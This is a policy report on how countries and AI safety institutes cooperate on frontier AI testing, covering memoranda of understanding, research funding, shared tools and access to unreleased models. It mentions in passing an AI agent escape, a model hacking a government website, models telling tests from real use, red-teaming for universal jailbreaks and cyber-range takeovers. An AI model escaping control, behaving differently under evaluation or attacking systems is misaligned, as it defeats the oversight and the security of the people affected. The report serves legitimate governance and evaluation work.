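Secrecy is the best reason to keep a group small. A good test of whether a model helps someone build a weapon itself contains dangerous knowledge, and each new member is another place it can leak from. Close allies already have cleared staff and secure networks to exchange such material. They also tend to fear the same attackers, so if a model is good at breaking into power grids, they can go straight to deciding what to do. A group that includes the likely attacker would first have to argue about whether to share the finding.

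At the Evian summit in June 2026, President Macron said that democracies want to keep advanced systems away from authoritarian regimes, so their security and cybersecurity agencies should start by cooperating with each other (KSAT, *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI*, 2026). Leaders there also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give approved countries or companies outside the United States access to advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences (Japan Today, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Sources quoted in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) presented the scheme as a way for Americans and Europeans to exchange innovations without helping China catch up.

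But the scheme came up because President Trump had just told Anthropic to block foreign nationals, even those from close allies, from its most advanced models. A small group can also be held up by a member it can't do without. The other six G7 countries could set up a testing group without the United States, but they have little power over most frontier developers. Le Hénanff says France will now pursue the idea in Europe through INESIA, its AI institute, and Inria, its national research institute for digital science.

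An organiser can test the argument that secrecy justifies a small group by counting how many of the last year's findings were too sensitive to send to every member of the Network. If most were, a small group is worth the loss of reach. If nearly all could have gone to everyone, the organiser needs a better reason for leaving countries out.

### A broad technical network

Countries that build no frontier models still have banks, hospitals and ministries that rely on them, and they see failures that the developer's home government may never look for. They need a way to record those failures before they can report them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents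 and sharing near misses. Thirteen of the 24 were high-income countries, so the share worldwide is probably lower.

Joining a technical network is one way to fill that gap, since it gives a new institute tools and people to consult. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend low-cost public testing tools, materials in local languages and long-term technical support. They emphasize whether recipients can maintain and update the tools themselves, which is a fairer measure of success than the number of workshops held.

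A government that had no part in choosing a test has less reason to accept the result, especially if the result would keep a useful product out of its market. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in February 2026 that a handful of countries cannot decide the future of AI, according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*.

A group of ten takes longer to agree than a group of three, and its members will hold back their most sensitive questions. Holding back matters little for work on testing methods, which the members want to publish anyway, but a great deal when they test whether a model can help someone build biological weapons. The case for a broad group would be stronger if members without frontier developers found faults that the others had missed, or if their regulators and public buyers used the shared methods. If these members only add their names to documents,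 the larger group gains little besides legitimacy.

### Bringing China in

The strongest reason for including China is that allies can't see what a Chinese laboratory is training now and have no assurance of hearing about it if a model there escapes control. They can already test Chinese open-weight models, but only after release. Chinese developers are also close enough to the frontier that a safety practice followed only by allies wouldn't cover some of the most capable models in use.

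The Trump administration has accepted part of this argument. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would draw up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting hold of powerful models. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) quotes him as adding that such talks were possible "because we are in the lead". By that reasoning, the talks depend on the American lead lasting. In September Trump put that lead at a year or more, whereas AISI's cyber tests showed the best Chinese open-weight models only months behind. The two estimates measure different things, but a shrinking gap would weaken Bessent's reason for talking as the risk grew.

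Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the dialogue at their Washington summit that month. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' wording, which is nearly identical except that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "AI Dialogue". Officials are to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a separate channel is to carry reports of incidents. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House did not give a starting date for the channel or settle which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose.

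Bessent went further on 10 November, when he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen nine days later, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account does include a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. None of these announcements includes a joint test.

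Cooperation with China faces clear obstacles. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. After the meeting, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that any AI-based attack comes from them. The OpenAI model's hack of an Australian government website contradicts that claim. Trump had already told reporters that he would rather not "integrate" with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Testing can also reveal secrets, because a country that sees how its rival measures cyber capability learns something about what the rival can do.

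Chinese proposals for cooperation vary in ambition. At the 2025 Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in South Korea, Xi proposed a global body to govern AI (Regan, 2025, *China's Xi in the limelight at Pacific summit*). The World Internet Conference report makes a more modest and more usable proposal. Its contributors include Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, but also the British Standards Institution and the French group SaferAI, and it carries a disclaimer that it represents no country's position.

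Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose that countries first exchange methods and run joint evaluations, and only then "gradually explore" recognising each other's results. They observe that the same model can yield different conclusions under different risk categories, benchmarks and attack scenarios. A government that recognised another's results from the outset would therefore have to accept results it couldn't interpret. They also want evaluators to report a model's harmful capabilities separately from the risk that remains with safeguards in place, which would stop one country from comparing its own model with safeguards to another's without them.

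A cautious first step would be a joint evaluation of an open-weight model on a non-military question, such as whether an agent follows instructions hidden in a web page. Neither side would have to hand over a model or a secret. Allies would have evidence for going further if a Chinese institute reported an unflattering result about a Chinese model, or if one side used the new channel to tell the other about a real incident before the press reported it. If neither side uses the channel during an incident that both governments knew about, allies should treat the dialogue as diplomacy and keep their testing plans separate.

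### The American objection to global rules

Which governments join depends partly on what they must sign, and the United States limits that most tightly. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said in February 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI". Telegraph India reports that he took this position because AI cannot bring a better future under bureaucratic oversight and centralised control. He also said that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country, and that real sovereignty meant using the best available technology for one's own people. The American offer is therefore that allies buy American systems and set their own national policies.

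Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called it "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people have to watch. But after meeting Xi, he said both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Vice President JD Vance also seemed open to some international rules in Paris in 2025. eWeek's *US and UK Decline 'Inclusive and Sustainable' Paris AI Summit Declaration* quotes him asking for international regimes that "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it".

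These statements rule out a new international authority more clearly than they rule out agreements between governments. The United States has accepted a bilateral dialogue, a technical network and a supply-chain pact, none of which can impose requirements on American companies. An ally that wants American participation should probably offer a shared procedure that existing agencies can carry out, and avoid the word "governance".

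The objection to a global body has practical merit as well as an ideological basis. Such a body would give a say over American models to governments that neither build them nor suffer from delays, and it would be hard to reform once it existed. The objection would be stronger if there were evidence that common tests delay useful products without finding serious faults. Incidents that cross borders weaken it, because the country that suffers the harm has no say in the decisions of the country that could prevent it.

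### The British and French case for common standards

Britain stayed out of the 2025 Paris statement for nearly the opposite reason to the United States. Olson reports in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* that a government spokesperson said the text didn't provide "enough practical clarity on global governance". However, Britain is on the Dutch list of signatories to the new Paris Declaration, and Libnanews reports that it wants to advance international standards while encouraging uses such as cancer and dementia treatment.

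France starts from the fact that models cross borders. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* quotes the signatories of the Paris text as writing that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Some developers agree. At Evian, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum to set globally accepted testing standards.

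A common standard constrains a government less than a common rule does, because each country still decides how to act on the shared measurements. This is the main answer to the American complaint about centralised control. It holds only as long as market access does not depend on the standard, and American officials have some reason to doubt that European regulators will keep the two separate.

### CeSIA's objection to the Paris Declaration

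Stanciuc reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA considers the Paris declaration too weak. CeSIA says the declaration has no enforcement, and that the companies that promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing accepted no shared limits on risk. A company can therefore break its promises without penalty. Even with enforcement, each company would still set its own risk thresholds, as under the Seoul commitments.

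CeSIA wants common red lines, meaning limits that no developer may cross, and an international body to verify that developers respect them. Otherwise, it argues in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, companies and governments will abandon, evade or ignore their voluntary principles. It helped organise the *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, a global call for such limits supported by more than 300 prominent figures, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. In *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the declaration Canada had joined, but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up.

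The Élysée defends the declaration by saying that it brings together, for the first time, companies' commitments to a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). This overstates the novelty, since sixteen companies had made joint promises in Seoul two years earlier, but the Paris text does put governments and developers under the same set of commitments. Martin-Bariteau concedes that a non-binding statement sends a signal. Defenders can also argue that enforcement belongs to national authorities, though that helps only in countries that already have standards to enforce.

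A harder question for CeSIA is who would sign a binding text. Its own *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions* describes a discouraging precedent in autonomous weapons. Some 130 countries have expressed support for an agreement on them, but Russia, the United States and Israel have not, and no legally binding instrument exists. A treaty on frontier models without the United States would likewise lack a key country.

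The declaration will soon provide evidence on whether voluntary commitments are enough. If signatories fill the promised public repository with results that embarrass them, the commitments are having a real effect. If two developers get similar results on a dangerous-capability test and only one holds its model back, the case for a shared limit becomes very strong.

### Inspection on the nuclear model

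The most developed alternative to voluntary promises is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors to check what states do with nuclear material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how an AI version could work, based on compute, the processing power used to train a model.

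Each state would start by regulating its own developers. A developer would notify its government before any training run above a compute threshold; Belfield uses 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It would also submit a risk assessment, protect the model against theft and accept outside tests before release. Governments would base the threshold on compute because they can know it in advance, whereas a model's capabilities often become clear only after training.

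An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national regimes. Belfield has it grow out of existing bodies in stages:

1. AI institutes run their first evaluations of frontier models.
2. They develop their international network.
3. Governments use the AI summits to agree common safety requirements.
4. The agency begins to monitor whether states comply.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

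Governments have done the first two and stalled at the third, because the summits have produced companies' own frameworks and no common requirements.

States would join to get the most advanced AI chips. Under a companion Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import them. A registry would give each chip an identity, and auditors would check at random that chips were still where their owners said. Auditors could also send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A late response may mean that the chip is being used for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the operator's data stays private.

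The nuclear comparison is strongest for the supply chain. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Frontier training is also hard to hide. He estimated that the largest run possible by 2030 would need about five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. An inspectorate would have to monitor only five to ten companies.

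The comparison with nuclear inspections holds less well for what inspectors are trying to contain, because anyone who steals or downloads a model's parameters can copy them endlessly, which is impossible with enriched uranium. CeSIA, which supports the idea, grants that nuclear sites and data centres differ in obvious ways. A chip audit can show that someone ran a large computation but not whether the resulting model is dangerous, so the agency would still need evaluators with access to the model.

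Belfield says his proposals would be much less effective if algorithms improved sharply or developers learned to spread training over many sites. Part of this has already happened. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh report that further training after the main run and extra computing while a model works on a problem have significantly improved performance on complex tasks. A threshold based only on the main training run would miss those gains.

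The chip incentive may also be weakening. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they may buy under licence because China is trying to build its own. He also thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, an offer of chips could still attract China for some time, but it loses value every year that governments spend negotiating, and Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades.

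The best evidence that an inspection regime works would be a trial between two allies in which one hides a training run in its own data centre and the other's auditors find it. If the auditors can't find it with the host's full cooperation, inspections can't support a treaty with a rival.

### An allied project to build the models

Under Belfield's other proposal, the United States and its allies would join companies in a public-private partnership that carries out the largest training runs at a few heavily guarded sites. Allied governments would see a model during training without having to ask developers for access, because they would be helping to build it. The partnership would begin with a pilot, receive more funding if the pilot worked, absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries.

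Security is a large part of the appeal of a joint project. Belfield noted in 2024 that no developer had reached the third of five protection levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Belfield also argues that a joint project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a single company or state.

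The political conditions have since worsened. An administration that restricts allies' use of finished American models is unlikely to invite them to take part in the training run. Governments in the partnership would also be testing a product they had invested in, so the partnership would need an evaluator independent of the project.

Researchers from Canada and Europe, including Yoshua Bengio, have proposed a multinational project in which states pool computing infrastructure, data and talent. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented their plan as a response to the concentration of AI capabilities. Such a project could give middle powers a model of their own and some experience testing one from the inside, but it would not give them access to the American models their citizens already use. The case for either project would be stronger if a pilot attracted a leading developer and its members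 learned about dangerous capabilities earlier than institutes that rely on voluntary access.

### Checking promises before enforcing them

An organiser who can't get a treaty can still make a voluntary promise easier to check. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish three levels of verification. The first is reviewing a company's commitments and compliance records, the second is testing how the model behaves, and the third is using technical evidence, such as hardware that attests to what a chip has been running or audits that keep the underlying data private. Allied institutes already have the skills to test behaviour. The technical methods need more research, and they matter most between governments that don't trust each other.

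Some Americans who are wary of regulation also favour research on verification. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to develop verification technology faster so that agreements with rivals become possible, even though they are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm. They also want to extend the American lead over China, partly to have more leverage in negotiations. Their approach lets a government prepare for a binding agreement before deciding whether to sign one.

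This suggests that a first agreement among allies should be a short promise with a deadline and a named body to check compliance. For example, members could promise to send partners a summary within ten working days of completing each evaluation, and one institute could publish who was late. This would not need a treaty. A vaguer promise, such as "We will share safety information where appropriate", is almost impossible to break. After a year, the organiser would know whether members keep specific promises when they are inconvenient. Repeated failures would be a reason to seek a legal duty, provided that a law could apply to the members who failed.

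## Agreements between two institutes, and the research, tools and staff they share

Two institutes can agree on a short, checkable promise more easily than ten can. They usually put it in a memorandum of understanding, which states both sides' intentions but isn't legally binding. Britain has several. Baroness Lloyd wrote in a parliamentary answer of March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) that AISI had agreements with the American centre, Singapore's institute and other partners, and that it worked particularly closely with Britain's security partners on national security.

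### Four British agreements compared

Britain and the United States made their agreement on 1 April 2024, five months after announcing their institutes. According to the summary in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes planned to develop a shared approach to evaluation, including methods, infrastructure and procedures, and to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. By the end of the year, they had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

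The table sets that agreement beside three from 2026. A dash means that the governments' published accounts contain nothing on the point.

| | UK–US, April 2024 | UK–Australia, May 2026 | UK–Canada, October 2026 | UK–Norway, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Intended across all the institutes' work | Intended, on capabilities, risks and testing practice | Promised, with regular exchanges | Will explore |
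| Joint tests | At least one intended, on a public model | – | Will explore coordinated evaluations | – |
| Staff exchange | Will explore | Possible, in the British account only | Will explore | – |
| Research | Intended, on technical safety | Intended, on measuring, testing and managing risks | No joint project, but regular exchanges on methods | Will explore exchanges on research policy and funding |
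| Standards | Intended, with other governments | Intended, on best practice for testing | Promised work on interoperable standards | Will explore ways to coordinate |
| Money | – | – | – | None promised; depends on available resources |
| Confidentiality | Laws and contracts limit sharing | – | Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting | Each side's laws and policies apply |

A government that promises to explore staff exchanges can keep its promise just by discussing them. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers "committed to explore" six areas, including computing infrastructure, defence, quantum technology, and cooperation between AISI and its Norwegian partner, AI Norway. Norway still gains something, because it is not a member of the Network and now has a direct way to learn about AISI's testing methods.

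The UK and Canada weakened their commitment to exchange staff when they renewed their agreement. In May 2024, they said they would put measures in place for professional exchanges and secondments, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024). They also said they would share computing power, and that AISI would give Canada's institute part of its own priority access to the British research computers. In the renewal, announced more than two years later in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two sides are only "exploring" staff exchanges, and the announcement does not mention shared computing.

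Britain and Canada have strengthened their promise to share information. They now plan to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with Australia, New Zealand and the United States, so the institutes don't have to build their own secure channel.

The two governments' accounts of the Australian agreement differ on staff exchanges. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the agreement makes them possible. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists information sharing, joint research and support for the Network, but no exchanges. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time and probably had few people to lend. Officials in a third country who want to copy an agreement should ask for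 the signed text, because each government's announcement emphasises what suits that government.

Britain and the United States signed a further agreement, the Technology Prosperity Deal, at Chequers in September 2025. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* gives the full text. The two institutes are to work towards best practice in measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff. The commitment on staff is firmer than in the 2024 memorandum. But the deal also covers nuclear power, quantum computing and 6G, and it takes effect only alongside substantive progress on a wider trade agreement, so a tariff dispute could delay staff exchanges. The deal leaves existing agreements unchanged, so the 2024 memorandum doesn't depend on the trade talks. This is a good argument for giving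 institutes their own agreement.

### The clauses a drafter has to settle

None of the British accounts describes procedure in much detail. A drafter can start instead from the clauses of the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026). It is only a few pages long, and a drafter can learn as much from what it omits as from what it includes.

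The memorandum's best feature is a pair of deadlines. Within 30 days of it taking effect, each side must tell the other in writing which body and officials are in charge. Within 180 days, the two must write a joint workplan. If the memorandum took effect when Australia published it on 5 March 2026, the workplan was due at the start of September. A drafter could strengthen this by requiring the two sides to publish the plan, so that outsiders can tell whether it was written.

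The agreement should name a post as well as a person as the contact, because a partner who knew only the American centre's director would have had to find a new contact twice in 2026. It should also cover successor bodies. The Norwegian statement already names the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which is replacing DSIT, as the British coordinator.

#### Classified and confidential material

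The memorandum between Australia and Canada does not authorise anyone to share classified material. This keeps the agreement simple and lets people without clearances work under it, but the most serious findings about weapons or cyberattacks will need another route. The agreement should name that route, as Britain and Canada's agreement does with the Five Eyes. Norway is outside the Five Eyes, so its statement directs cooperation on cybersecurity through its own national cyber authority and its partner's.

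Material that can do harm, such as a set of test questions about growing a pathogen, may carry no security marking in the country that wrote it. The Australian and Canadian text makes anything that either side supplies confidential by default, with the usual exceptions for material that is already public or that the recipient obtained independently. The recipient doesn't need permission to disclose material to a third party, but it "will seek to provide reasonable notice" and will warn the third party that the material is confidential.

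The text does not cover storage. A drafter should settle which computers may hold the material, who may open it, when the recipient must delete it, and how quickly the recipient must report a leak. AI testing raises its own question of whether the recipient may put the material through a commercial model, since an institute that uses a developer's model to score answers sends that developer the questions.

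#### Who owns the results

The two countries leave intellectual property to separate agreements, such as licences or research contracts. This is sensible for patents, because few joint tests will produce one, but it postpones the most likely problem, which is protecting the test questions. Once a developer has seen the questions, it can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the test useless to both institutes.

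A workable default would let each institute keep what it brought and let both use what they make together. Neither could give shared test questions to a developer, or publish them, without the other's written consent. The same rule should cover transcripts of a model's answers, which often reveal the questions.

#### The developer's consent

Access to a model is the most valuable thing institutes have, but they often don't own that access. Under the British and American summary, the institutes share information in accordance with national laws and regulations "and contracts". A contract with a developer may forbid an institute to pass on what it learns, so AISI can't promise a partner more than the companies allow.

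The remedy belongs mostly in the contract with the developer. When an institute negotiates access, it should ask for the right to share with named partners. It should ask separately about each kind of material, because a developer may readily let a partner see a one-page summary, hesitate over full transcripts, and refuse to let the partner use the model itself. The agreement between the institutes can then list what each may currently share. That list should include each institute's own methods and software from the start, because sharing them needs nobody else's consent.

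#### Publication, money and exit

Australia and Canada will coordinate before releasing general information to the public, and each will acknowledge the other's role. They haven't settled what happens if only one side wants to publish a result. Such a disagreement could easily arise with the American centre, which has stopped publishing results on named models. Without a rule, the reluctant side can block publication by not replying. A fixed comment period, say fifteen working days, would prevent this. Afterwards, either side could publish its own results and note that the other disagreed or had not responded.

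Under the memorandum, each side pays its own costs, neither funds the other, and neither should expect the other to spend more. The American and British technology deal also commits nobody to spending. Such clauses are normal, and they make a memorandum easy to sign because no finance ministry has to approve it. But they also mean that the work competes with everything else the institute does, so the workplan should specify staff time for each project, even if it doesn't specify a sum of money.

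Either country can leave on six months' notice, and the two would then consult about unfinished work. The American and British deal uses 180 days if the two sides can't agree on a date. Neither text is binding, so a partner who has lost interest can stop answering, and the notice period offers little protection. Drafters should focus on protecting material already shared. The confidentiality terms should continue after the agreement ends, and the leaving side should return or delete the other's test questions.

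### Paying for research together

Institutes declare shared intentions more often than they share research money. The largest example of shared funding is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend and remain under human control. In February 2026, new partners brought the total to £27 million and the project announced its first 60 grants, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

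More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose the winners. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and recipients can also get computing credits and advice from AISI's researchers.

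The projects go well beyond routine testing. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could constrain an AI system. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method with more predictable results. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, both in ordinary language that people can inspect.

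Computer Weekly reported that Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board, alongside Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln. The reviewers and the moderation board, not the advisers, assessed the proposals. Any government thinking of joining such a fund should still ask to see its conflict-of-interest rules, because the field is small and the best advisers will often be applicants too.

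The same goes for companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners. OpenAI says its money pays for more of the projects that AISI's existing process has vetted and does not influence that process, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. This seems plausible for the first round, but the independence of the process would be tested more if AISI proposed to fund work that made a donor's models look unsafe.

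Britain has two foreign government partners. According to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*, Canada's institute pledged C$1 million. This is about 2 per cent of the eventual total. The institute paid through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which runs part of the institute's programme. Four Canadian researchers won funding. Two of them are at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, which reported that their money came from CIFAR's programme (Amii, 2026). Canada therefore seems to have joined a common selection process while paying researchers at home. Other governments could copy this arrangement, since a minister can defend paying domestic researchers much more easily than paying a foreign agency.

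Australia's institute, the other partner, had joined by February 2026, three months before Australia and Britain signed their memorandum, so two institutes can evidently fund the same project without a memorandum. The American centre is not a funder, although many of the researchers are American.

The project's weak point is that partners cannot rely on further rounds. In February AISI said that applications for the second round would open in the summer. By mid-August it was saying on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A partner that had set money aside for the second round would have had to find another use for it.

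### Inspect, the shared testing software

Inspect has probably done more for cooperation than any memorandum. AISI released it in May 2024, and anyone can download, use and change it.

*BenchMarker* (2026) describes three parts of an evaluation in Inspect. The task is the set of questions or problems, with the correct answers, if any. The solver is whatever attempts them, usually a model with its instructions and tools. The scorer checks whether each attempt succeeded, by comparing it with the correct answer or using a model as a judge. For a cyber test, the task might be forty programs with hidden flaws, the solver an agent with a command line, and the scorer a script that checks whether the agent found the flaw.

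Because the parts are separate, institutes can share some and keep others private. A British team could give a Canadian team its scorer and the settings for its agent while keeping the forty programs secret. The Canadians could then write forty programs of their own and run an equivalent test. Inspect also records what the model did at each step, so a second team can look for the point where a run went wrong.

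Several leading evaluators have adopted Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research, a British group that studies deceptive behaviour in models, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. METR, an American evaluator, built its cloud testing platform on Inspect. *BenchMarker*, an academic toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, also runs on it. AISI lists "other government institutions" among the users but doesn't name them, so it is harder to judge how much governments use it.

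In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute counted more than 50 contributors to the Inspect testing framework, including other institutes and frontier developers, and a later count was more than 240. A companion collection holds over 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research argued in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that the benefits grow as more developers use the same framework, because a common format makes tests easier to exchange. But an error in the shared software affects everyone who uses it, and two institutes that get the same wrong answer from the same bug may take it for confirmation.

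A new institute needs more than software for writing tests, so AISI has also published its Engineering Playbook, a guide in five layers. The first covers the evaluations, and the second covers isolating them so that code written by a model can't reach other systems. The third manages and records calls to the companies' models. The fourth is the researcher's working environment, and the fifth covers the large computers needed to run the biggest open-weight models. An institute starting from nothing, as Australia's was this year, could save many months by following the playbook.

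Open software also can't be taken back by any government. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes Inspect's release as a partial safeguard, because public testing tools survive changes in the institution that made them. If a future British government closed AISI, other institutes could keep using and improving Inspect. But the paper also notes that a testing tool gives nobody the authority to act on the test results.

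### Staff exchange

Nearly every agreement mentions exchanging staff, but none of the published accounts gives a number of people, a length of stay or a start date. Institutes have good reason to want exchanges, because much of the skill in testing a model is hard to write down, such as knowing when an agent has failed because of a broken tool rather than a lack of ability. Staff will learn this faster by working beside an experienced team for three months than by reading its guidance.

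Staff exchanges face practical obstacles. A visitor may need a security clearance that the host country can't quickly grant, and a developer's contract may limit access to the host's own employees. Small institutes also can't spare their best people, who are the ones the partner wants. A serious agreement on exchanges would specify a first secondment of, say, two people for three months, with the home institute paying their salaries, and list the systems they may use. Work on open-weight models is a sensible start because it avoids both the clearance and contract problems.

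An office abroad can serve some of the same purposes as a secondment. In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute announced that it would open one in San Francisco, partly to work closely with the American institute and partly to hire. An office costs more, but its staff stay under one employer's rules.

### The International AI Safety Report

Institutes that use the same tools may still disagree about what the research as a whole shows. The International AI Safety Report, which the countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned in 2023, is the main attempt to give governments a common account of that research. Bengio chairs the report and AISI provides its secretariat. In their 2024 partnership, Britain and Canada said they expected their institutes to help produce future editions together.

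Independent researchers write the report and decide its final wording. More than thirty governments, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, each name a representative to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. Unlike the summaries of the UN's climate reports, the text does not need governments' line-by-line approval, so it is quicker to produce and harder for one country to weaken. However, naming a panel member does not mean a government has agreed to the findings.

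More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, which appeared in February 2026. It reports that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real work. Testers could therefore miss a dangerous capability. Two institutes planning joint work have reason to spend some of their time checking whether their tests measure the right thing, instead of only running more of them.

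The report reviews existing research and includes no new tests of models. Each annual edition also goes out of date quickly. The February edition, for example, predates the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. Officials can use the report to establish what was known at the start of a negotiation, but they will need the institutes' own results for anything about the latest models.

### Recognising an empty agreement

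No budget, no named project and no publications within a year together suggest that an agreement exists mainly for the announcement. Any one of these alone proves little. The 2024 summary of the British and American agreement mentions no money, but it includes a promise to run a specific test, and the institutes published joint results before the end of the year.

The earlier agreement between Britain and Canada has had mixed results. It led to Canadian money for the Alignment Project fourteen months after the announcement, but the two countries are still exploring secondments. The Norwegian statement starts with no budget or named project, and November 2027 will be a fair time to judge it. AISI and AI Norway could produce a result much sooner by testing how well an open-weight model's safeguards hold up in Norwegian, which would need little money and no developer's consent.

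The third sign is harder to apply to secret work, because partners can't publish classified findings. They can still publish a count, such as two joint tests completed and five reports exchanged in a year. The count should exclude meetings and visits, which are frequent even when an agreement leads to no real work. An official whose minister wants to sign an agreement can largely avoid an empty one by asking the two institutes to choose their first project before anyone sets a date for the ceremony.

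## Getting unreleased models to testers in another country

Two institutes that have chosen their first project still need a model to test. If the model is unreleased, they need the developer's consent and sometimes, as Britain found in 2026, the consent of the developer's government.

### What each form of access lets a tester conclude

Access can range from a login to working in the developer's office, and evaluators have not agreed on how much is enough. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the EU's code of practice for developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it.

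The simplest way to give testers in another country access to an unreleased model is an account on the interface that customers will use. Testers send requests over the internet to a model with all its safeguards in place, which is the right set-up for measuring how well those safeguards work. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, AISI, the American government and several private groups joined the company's staff in attacking the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of forbidden help. This result doesn't rule out that such a method exists, and Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find one eventually.

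The developer risks little because the model stays on its own servers, but the tester's questions pass through them. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks. An institute with secret questions would want an exemption from such a rule.

To measure what a model can do, testers need an interface with the safeguards reduced or removed. AISI used one to test three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Each model started on an outside machine without login details and had to take over the research division's Windows systems. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

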